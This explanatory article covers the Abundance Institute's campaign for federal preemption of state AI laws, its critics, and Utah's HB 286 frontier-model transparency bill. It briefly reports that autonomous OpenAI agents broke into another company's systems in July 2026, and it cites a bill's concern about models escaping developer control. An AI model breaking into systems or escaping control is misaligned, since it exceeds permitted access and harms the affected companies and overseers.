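# Criticism of the Abundance Institute by AI safety advocates and state officials

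## What is the Abundance Institute, and why does it oppose state AI laws?

The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit policy group in Salt Lake City, Utah, that promotes new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI) and energy. Its staff want Congress to set one national policy for AI and to override the state AI laws they regard as restrictive. Many state officials, consumer groups and AI safety advocates (groups that seek rules against severe harm from advanced AI) oppose that plan, mainly because they worry that Congress would override state rules before writing any of its own.

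Christopher Koopman, a lawyer who previously ran a policy center at Utah State University, founded the Abundance Institute and is its chief executive. The institute's LinkedIn page gives 2024 as its founding year. The University of Utah's profile *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* puts the staff at 12 people, who write, make videos, hold events and talk to officials in state capitols. Koopman's model is the early World Wide Web, which grew up with little regulation. He told the university that the institute speaks for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". A November 2024 copy of the institute's website lists shaping policy before a technology goes mainstream as one of its aims.

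Besides Koopman, three people speak for the institute on AI. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was filing comments on its behalf by March 2024. The November 2024 staff list includes Chilson as head of AI policy, the same title Chilson held in January 2026. Taylor Barkley was director of public policy by May 2024. Kevin Frazier, who leads a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, came later. Frazier is not on the 2024 list of fellows, but Stanford Law School's 2026 conference biography, *Kevin Frazier*, lists Frazier as a senior fellow.

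The Abundance Institute's name sometimes leads people to confuse it with the wider "abundance" movement, which is separate and draws on Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book. The two can even disagree about AI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) complained that the movement had taken up the fear of AI that the institute exists to fight.

### Preemption, the patchwork and two kinds of law

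Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject, to an extent that depends on the federal law's wording. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have gone much further by stopping states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years.

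An AI-specific law singles out AI systems or the companies that build them. One example is the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill that Republican state representative Doug Fiefia put forward. It would require developers of frontier models (the most capable and costly general-purpose models of their time) to publish plans for public safety and child protection. A technology-neutral law, such as a law against fraud, applies whether or not anyone used AI. Someone who uses an AI voice clone to empty a pensioner's bank account commits the same offense as someone who does an impression over the phone. Bills often call technology-neutral laws "generally applicable", and preemption proposals tend to leave them in place.

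Supporters use "patchwork" to mean many differing state AI laws that a company must follow at once. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that President Trump called in November 2025 for one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The institute's staff had already been using the word for months.

### The case for one national policy

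Two documents from spring 2025 set out the argument most fully. Chilson and Smith (2025), *Comment on Request for Information*, is a March 14 filing on the federal government's planned AI strategy. The other is Chilson's April 2 testimony to a House subcommittee. Both carry a note that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's, but Chilson runs the institute's AI work and the filing bears its name, so it seems fair to treat both documents as the institute's case.

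Chilson and Smith describe AI models as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a particular purpose. The company that trains a model usually does not control how others adapt it or build it into products, so they argue that the law should focus on the deployer (the business that puts the model to a particular use) or the person who misuses it. Their example is New York's law on deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings that imitate real people), which applies to people who make and spread harmful deepfakes but not to the makers of image generators.

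That example suggests the institute's opposition has limits, because New York's law is a state AI law. Chilson also told Congress that some pending state bills were helpful and addressed real state concerns. The institute objects most strongly to laws that put duties on model developers, which are the laws AI safety advocates care most about.

The institute also objects to the number of state AI bills. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 in state legislatures at the end of February 2025 and expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. By April, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) put the figure above 900. These counts cover bills introduced, though, and companies only have to obey those that pass. The main enacted law in the filing is Colorado's broad AI statute, which Chilson and Smith say nobody knows how to implement.

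Later events partly support both sides. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states had retreated from wide-ranging bills after governors vetoed or derailed them. States then turned to narrower bills on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to try to prevent a catastrophe. The typical state law may therefore be lighter than Chilson feared in 2025. But states were passing more laws, on scattered subjects, and Congress had stalled, which is roughly how one would expect a patchwork to form.

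Chilson also objects to the cost of complying with state AI laws. Compliance takes lawyers, paperwork and engineering, and much of that expense is no lower for small firms. A hypothetical $1 million compliance bill would be 10% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million a year, but 0.001% for one that brings in $100 billion. Conflicting rules increase the cost further. Chilson adds a political argument from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that established firms often use their influence to shape regulation so that it keeps rivals out. On this view, a law meant to restrain the largest AI companies could protect them from competition.

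The mechanism is plausible, and economists have taken it seriously for half a century, but Chilson's testimony cites no estimate of what a particular state AI law costs a small company. The argument also fits some laws much better than others. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out, but few small firms can afford to train a frontier model. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model has more to fear from a law like Colorado's than from a requirement that the model's developer publish a safety plan. Chilson has a better point about open models, which anyone can download. Small companies depend on these models, so a state rule that discouraged their release would hurt those companies even if it didn't apply to them directly.

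The institute also objects to how state laws affect the interstate market. A developer that puts a model online offers it in all fifty states at once, and will often find it easier to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to build a separate version for each state. One legislature can then set policy for people who never elected it, which Chilson calls "extraterritorial" regulation. Chilson and Smith wanted the Justice Department to support private lawsuits on this ground under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade, even when Congress hasn't legislated.

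They also asked the president to declare a single "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" regime for the country. Under their proposals, federal agencies would issue guidance on when a state's AI rules would cost it money from federal programs, including those for chip factories and rural broadband. Federal contractors selling AI would be exempt from state AI rules that interfered with their contracts, and Congress would preempt restrictive state laws. In January 2026 Chilson signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which backed temporary preemption while Congress worked towards a lasting national approach. Most critics object to preempting state laws before that national approach is in place.

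The institute's staff would rather have government punish actual harms than guard against imagined ones, and existing law already covers fraud, discrimination and defective products. That position is moderate on its own, but Chilson and Smith also proposed two changes to the law that would favor developers. A "negative liability" law would limit developers' liability for damage that other people cause with their models. A safe harbor would exempt developers that follow a set of light-touch practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements. With both in place, existing law would still apply to people who use a model to commit fraud, and perhaps to businesses that deploy it, but it would apply to developers much less than it does now.

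### What the institute thinks about AI risk

The institute's opposition to state AI laws rests on a judgment about how dangerous AI is. Barkley co-wrote the fullest statement of that judgment, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. They grant that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue soberly. They object to talk of human extinction, which they think crowds out everything else and pushes politicians towards drastic rules.

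The primer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as examples of extreme rhetoric. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think some AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. They also think a network of wealthy donors has paid for much of the research and advocacy on extinction risk. They list the funders behind two open letters from 2023, one calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and one comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

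People far from the institute's politics share some of this suspicion. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) urged readers to treat the apocalyptic talk of AI chief executives as misdirection. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive, and marketing is a poor explanation for some of these warnings. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so he no longer had a product to promote, and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

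In early 2026, Chilson disputed the extinction argument in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot fully specify their goals, so a superintelligent system would pursue aims that differ from ours and remove us when we got in the way. Chilson replies that their definition assumes the conclusion, because predicting and steering are separate abilities. Google Maps, for example, can predict a traffic jam but cannot clear it. Chilson writes that language models only predict and have "no ability to act in the world". The parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans, Chilson argues, are ordinary software that engineers design and understand.

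Chilson's second argument is about complex systems. He says that markets also predict and steer, and that they have made people rich even though nobody fully understands them. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to its actions, and that no amount of computing power could forecast everything they do. Chilson calls the book's remedy, a worldwide halt to AI research with airstrikes on rogue data centers as a last resort, "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He does accept that cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption are real risks.

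The claim that language models cannot act now looks wrong. In July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents that OpenAI had built broke into another company's systems, an episode Barrett describes as a cause of public alarm. The break-in falls under the cybersecurity risk that Chilson accepts and does not prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but it removes one of the review's main reasons not to worry. The point about complex systems still holds, but it shows only that controlling the world would be hard, and a system could do enormous damage without that much control.

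Rebutting Yudkowsky and Soares's book does little to weaken the case for state transparency laws. The book calls for an end to AI research, while the laws require developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Many people who worry about AI find the book unconvincing. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of the book and argues that it proves less than it states.

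### Why safety advocates reject the starting point

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues advise policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". This approach works fairly well for most products, because after someone gets hurt, a court awards damages and manufacturers take more care. Safety advocates think that the first harm from advanced AI could be too severe to recover from. The primer quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio making this argument: "If it's an existential risk, we may have one chance, and that's it."

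The problem begins with disasters much smaller than extinction. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $10 billion faces much the same financial penalty for a $10 billion disaster as for one a hundred times larger. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Chilson and Smith's test for new federal AI rules has the same problem. Officials would ask whether a rule reduces "empirical and significant risks", but a kind of accident that has never happened has no empirical record.

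The institute's side responds that caution also harms people. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues point to nuclear power, where they say fear of the bomb held back a cheap and abundant source of energy for decades. They are right that delay can lead to deaths, and that medicines that a rule prevented get little public attention. This is a strong argument against a ban on AI research but a fairly weak one against a requirement to publish a document.

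Waiting for harm before regulating may not lead to less regulation. In a 2026 commentary, LawAI, a legal research group, describes how the federal government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised a heavy-handed response that gave the affected company no due process. LawAI recommends passing legislation as soon as possible. People who share the institute's dislike of arbitrary government might find that argument more persuasive than any estimate of extinction risk.

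### Who the critics are

Most of the criticism is of preemption and does not name the institute. The consumer group Public Citizen called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed the president and federal agencies, contesting every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State attorneys general have also fought preemption.

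Of the institute's critics, Fiefia has the most direct dispute with it, because the two clashed over the Utah transparency bill. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead an AI group at the Future Caucus, which connects younger legislators from different states. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that the safety group Encode campaigned for the Utah bill, but that support is not in itself criticism of the institute. Watchdog groups instead criticize the funding of the institute and its allies.

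## Would blocking state AI laws leave AI without rules?

Critics of preemption most often warn of a regulatory vacuum, in which Congress blocks state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The 2025 moratorium would have come close to that. It would have left ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination in place but suspended the duties that states were starting to impose on AI developers, and Congress offered no federal duties to replace them. The main House proposals of 2026 do contain federal rules, so the criticism applies less to them.

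### The moratorium and its defeat

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later admitted she hadn't known the provision was there, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

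Under the proposed ban, states could keep laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up permits. They could also keep requirements that applied equally to AI and to other systems that did comparable jobs. They could not impose requirements on AI alone, including those on design, performance, documentation and civil liability, according to Baker McKenzie's *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban*.

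The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a bare majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. So the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal spending. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for building internet connections.

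Senators disagreed about how much federal money was tied to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored it, said that it bound only states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said that the Commerce Department could also have taken back BEAD money it had already committed, Broadband Breakfast reported. If Cantwell was right, a rural state would have had little choice but to accept the moratorium.

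Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt more state laws. The deal collapsed, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*.

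That vote overstates the opposition to preemption, though opponents still cite it as proof that almost nobody wants it. At least one of the 99 senators, Cruz, wanted preemption but voted against his own language after failing to win over enough colleagues.

### What the officials objected to

Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May 2025, before the House vote. StateScoop quoted their complaint that the bill offered nothing to replace state laws, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". They thought it was irresponsible for Congress to stop states from acting on AI when it had failed to act itself. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because attorneys general enforce general consumer protection laws that would mostly have survived. But they were right that the bill contained no substitute for the laws it froze. No attorney general appears to have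 criticized the institute by name.

In June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states sent Congress a letter of their own. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the effort. The organizers included two AI safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), as well as Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction, according to the announcement *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

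The legislators mostly wanted to protect fairly ordinary laws, such as those on consumer transparency, patients and artists' rights. They also argued that states can respond faster than Congress and that a freeze would stop them from learning which rules work. Later that month ARI hosted a press conference for eight Republican legislators. One was Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google and called a decade "a lifetime in technology", as Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported.

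ARI did not object to preemption in principle. Its president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate on preemption of a targeted set of state AI laws" if a federal framework came with it. That is fairly close to the institute's stated goal of a single national policy, but the two groups differ over whether states should have to stop regulating AI before that policy exists.

### The replies to Kevin Frazier

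In the spring of 2025, two groups of critics responded by name to Kevin Frazier, now a senior fellow at the institute. Frazier and Adam Thierer had written in Lawfare, an online legal publication, that a patchwork of state laws could weaken American AI companies just as competition with China was growing. Frazier and Thierer urged Congress "to get serious about preemption".

Eight state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, replied in an open letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues). They accused Frazier and Thierer of offering "a false choice". Frazier and Thierer had compared a patchwork of state laws with a coherent federal law, but no such law was on offer. The real alternative to state legislation, the signers wrote, was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", because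 presidents can undo each other's executive orders. This is the strongest form of the charge that blocking state laws would leave a vacuum, because it requires only that state laws be better than nothing. The signers also complained that Frazier and Thierer never estimated what regulation would cost. Chilson's testimony doesn't estimate it either.

The Lawfare version of *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) left out the passage about Frazier and Thierer.

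Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is harder for the institute to dismiss than other critics because he thinks most proposed AI laws are terrible. Salib's (2025) *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* responded to Frazier's article against New York's RAISE Act and to earlier work by Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein. As it then stood, the act required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could seek between $10 million and $30 million from developers that failed to comply.

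Frazier had objected that key terms were vague, that the attorney general lacked resources, that the penalties suited neither large nor small companies, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib replied that one could make much the same objections to nearly any law. He argued that rejecting a decent state bill makes sense only if a better federal one is coming, and he saw no sign of one. He added that one state's safety law cannot create a patchwork, and that Congress could still step in later if conflicting laws accumulated.

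Salib's argument has held up fairly well. Eighteen months later, Congress still has not enacted a safety law for frontier models. He also predicted that states would find it easier to copy one another than to write incompatible rules, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do share a basic design. Frazier's side can fairly answer that similar laws still differ in their details, and that companies have to pay lawyers to review those differences.

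It is unclear whether anyone criticized here was at the institute when the criticism appeared. Frazier joined sometime between the institute's November 2024 staff list and 2026. Neither the open letter nor Salib's article mentions the institute. Thierer had co-written the institute's primer on technopanic but worked for R Street.

### "Protecting turf"

The institute's most direct answer to the officials was a Washington Times op-ed by Taylor Barkley, its director of public policy, and Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute. The James Madison Institute posted it on July 2, the day after the Senate vote. In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, Longe and Barkley (2025) cited the 260 legislators and 40 attorneys general and wrote that "they are not defending democracy; they are protecting turf". They asked why state officials could organize a national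 campaign against preemption but couldn't work together on coherent rules for AI.

The 260 politicians probably agreed that states should keep the power to regulate AI because that was much easier than agreeing on how to use it. Protecting their own authority may well have been part of the motive. But they can still be right that nobody else is using that power, and the op-ed does not identify any federal rules that would have replaced the state laws.

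Longe and Barkley's more substantive reply is that the moratorium would "simply require [states] to use existing laws or enact technology-neutral laws". States could still prosecute fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

The moratorium would have left fraud statutes in force. But it would have frozen any state law requiring developers to publish, before they release a model, a plan to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon, because that is a documentation requirement on AI models.

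The state could not easily save the requirement by rewriting it in neutral terms. The exception protected rules that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, and it is hard to say what non-AI product is comparable to a frontier model. A legislature could require every company with a dangerous product to publish a safety plan, but that law would be far more burdensome than the one it replaced, and the institute would presumably dislike it.

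So technology-neutral law would have covered much of what happens after someone gets hurt but very little of what a developer must do beforehand. The institute might accept this and see no problem with it. The dispute over a legal vacuum would then become a dispute over how dangerous AI is.

Their assurance about privacy is weaker. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota Democrat who wrote his state's privacy law, expected the moratorium to override its provisions on profiling consumers, even though they never mention artificial intelligence, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought it was reasonable to read the exceptions as protecting privacy law, but she said in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that nobody should count on judges to agree.

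### What history and the courts suggest

Much therefore depends on how judges would read the phrase "generally applicable". Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found that experts agree very little about what it means. California's transparency law, SB 53, would probably not qualify, because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It bars people from copying a musician's voice without permission by any technological means, so its wording is neutral, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to copy. Bullock found no case law that settles the question and expects courts to disagree. Neither the institute nor its critics can therefore be sure whether a given state protection would survive.

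Precedent also favors the critics, though not on every point. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies, including air travel, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They found that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal replacement. Even when Congress responded in less than a month to Vermont's new labeling requirement for genetically modified food, it substituted a weaker national standard.

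A LawAI essay on federalism points out that in 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes while also cutting back its own rules. That law is only a partial precedent for the AI moratorium, because it left most state aviation rules alone. The moratorium was unusual because it covered nearly a whole field and put nothing in place of the state laws it blocked.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that the chaos of conflicting state laws had not appeared by September 2025. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, but most were narrow. Many dealt with sexual deepfakes or political advertising, and others just set up a committee or paid for research. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers.

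But their study also supports part of the institute's case. They think federal regulation makes most sense for model development, because developers sell the same product nationwide and the federal government has the expertise on national security. They would start with national security risks and perhaps transparency rules, which is roughly what the 2026 bills ended up covering.

### From an executive order to a federal bill

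Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, but that attempt failed too. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws in a letter led by four states, including Utah, the institute's home state, according to NAAG (2025), the attorneys general's national association.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order's design somewhat supports Butler, because a president who could cancel state laws directly would not need a task force to sue over them.

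On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Future of Life Institute responded two days later in *Statement* (Jones, 2026). Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, said that preemption "without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans" and called the framework a handout to large technology companies. He was criticizing the administration and did not mention the Abundance Institute.

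Chilson defended the framework on April 8 against unnamed critics who had called it empty. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compared it to the term sheet companies exchange before negotiating a deal. He argued that anyone who saw only preemption in it was ignoring six of its seven sections, and pointed to protections for children, measures against AI-enabled fraud and help for workers. States would also keep control of zoning for data centers and of how their own agencies use AI.

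That reasonably answers anyone who thinks the document has no substance, but it answers the safety advocates less well, because nothing in Chilson's account of the other six sections deals with catastrophic accidents. The framework also protects nobody until Congress passes a law based on it, and Chilson concedes that the four pages "won't generate that law themselves".

Chilson also denied that the framework would give AI companies immunity, saying it would leave general tort law (the rules under which injured people sue) in place. If that is right, the framework is milder than the institute's own 2025 proposals, which included a "negative liability" law for developers.

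The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June, the Great American AI Act, went further towards answering the critics by pairing its three-year preemption with federal provisions on frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defines catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and the independent organizations that would verify developers' work. LawAI called the draft a comprehensive frontier safety bill and reported that Trahan had decided to support it because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

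Even so, the draft drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) agreed that the draft's transparency rules were worth having but objected to accepting a ban on state regulation in exchange, which it called the heart of the proposal.

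In a June 16 letter, 203 legislators from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, and ARI helped organize and write the letter, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The legislators wanted comprehensive federal protections first. They also predicted that technology companies would use the preemption in court against state laws that Congress did not intend to affect.

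This charge is narrower than the one from 2025, and it is fair. The draft's frontier provisions concerned catastrophic risk, but its ban covered every state law aimed at model development. The legislators' examples included laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse images. A state could have lost its power over those subjects without Congress enacting comparable rules.

The institute does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. The closest evidence is the Americans for Prosperity letter that Chilson signed in January, which backed temporary preemption and so is consistent with a three-year ban. Independent verification of developers fits less well with the "light touch" regime that Chilson has asked for, so the institute may not support the whole draft.

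In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). States could not add new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI. The criticism that blocking state laws leaves AI without rules hardly applies to this bill, since it would regulate the same three subjects on which it blocks new state duties. Critics can still argue that the federal rules are too weak.

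In November, Trahan proposed a change that would meet that complaint too. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Safety advocates have obvious reasons to like this, but the institute has reason to oppose it, because a floor would let the strictest state keep setting policy for the whole country.

### The rules in December 2026

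Congress has not passed any of these proposals. No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety plans or report safety incidents. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to share AI-generated revenge porn, and general laws on fraud and discrimination still apply. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it does not have the power to do this.

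The duties on frontier developers therefore come from the states. Since the start of 2026, California has required major developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, and other California laws cover training data and the detection of AI-generated content, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. If Congress blocked these laws today and passed nothing else, frontier developers would have no statutory duty to plan for a catastrophe.

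Colorado has already scaled back its AI law, the institute's main example of a bad state law, without action by Congress. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaces the 2024 AI Act and relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

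## Why did the institute and a Utah Republican clash over an AI transparency bill?

In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the national moratorium, Doug Fiefia wrote to Utah's two US senators asking them to remove it from the budget bill. Dozens of state legislators from both parties signed the letter, including Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They wrote that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and stop progress in states where lawmakers were working with industry.

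Fiefia and the institute still agreed on a good deal. Both liked Utah's regulatory "sandbox", in which companies test AI products under state supervision with some protection from penalties. In KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*, Christopher Koopman called a similar federal bill "definitely a Utah model".

The institute and Fiefia differed over what states should require of the companies that build frontier models. In *AI*, a slide presentation for Montana legislators, Barkley (2025) recommended two Utah laws to other states, one that makes companies disclose when people are dealing with generative AI and one that regulates mental health chatbots. But Barkley listed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as policies "not to follow". Two months later, Fiefia introduced a bill that closely resembled SB 53.

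### What HB 286 would have required

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, put most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The institute's argument about compliance costs for small firms is therefore weak against this bill. The bill also barred smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about their risks, but its civil penalties applied only to large ones.

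The bill would have required each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. The Utah Legislature's text defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's control. The plan would have had to explain how the company tested for dangerous capabilities, what it did about them and how it kept unreleased models secure.

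The bill also required a large developer to have a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. The plan had to address chatbot behavior that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or "severe emotional distress".

Before releasing a new model, the company had to publish summaries of its risk assessments, though it could redact trade secrets and security information. It had to report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical incident put people in imminent danger. Every three months, it also had to send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it was using internally.

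The bill would have given employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation, and required the state office to protect the identity of anyone who reported to it instead. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that just met the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine would have been 0.2% of annual revenue, so the bill relied more on publicity than on fines.

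Fiefia told a House committee that the bill "doesn't touch development". He had already removed a mandatory outside audit and state standards for safety protocols, according to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026). The text mostly supports him, since it set no technical standard and didn't require companies to get permission to release a model. But it did affect development slightly, because a company had to follow its own plan, and the plan had to cover security and internal use before release.

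The industry group TechNet said HB 286 went "well beyond" the laws in California and New York. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary favoring the bill, found that the child protection plan was the main addition to California's law and that the deadlines for reporting incidents were the same as California's. The bill also let Utah's AI office adjust its reporting procedures if federal requirements were at least as strict, which would have slightly reduced the patchwork problem.

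### The institute's objections

Kevin Frazier criticized two of Fiefia's bills in an interview with the Deseret News (2026) as the legislative session began in January. One was HB 286, and the other was a chatbot bill, later numbered HB 438, whose text Fiefia had not yet published. Frazier argued that AI companies already respond quickly to market pressure and that the bills treated AI as the cause of much deeper mental health problems among young people. He also thought they might raise First Amendment concerns by controlling what information people could get from AI. He wanted Utah to help residents make informed decisions instead of regulating on the basis of "speculative fears" and "a handful of unrepresentative users".

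The First Amendment objection fits the chatbot bill much better than HB 286. The chatbot bill would have barred chatbots from producing content that promoted suicide, self-harm, illegal activity or sexual behavior in conversations with minors, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. HB 286 did not restrict what chatbots could say. A company might argue that the state can't force it to publish a safety plan, but Frazier made a different constitutional argument.

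Frazier's point about unrepresentative users applies to the chatbot bill and to the child safety half of HB 286. He is right that a few terrible cases don't show how common the harm is. But HB 286 would have helped to measure this, and people who think the evidence is too thin have a reason to like that part of the bill, because companies would have reported incidents and the state office would have given legislators anonymized totals each year.

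The charge of speculation is fair for the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286, because in January no frontier model had caused a disaster on the scale the bill described. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents makes the worry about controlling AI less speculative, though the break-in fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

The market argument applies to both bills, but it works best for faults that customers can see. A parent may notice that a chatbot is giving a child bad advice, but cannot tell whether the developer skipped a safety test before launch. Publishing the plans and test results would have given residents some of the information Frazier wanted them to use.

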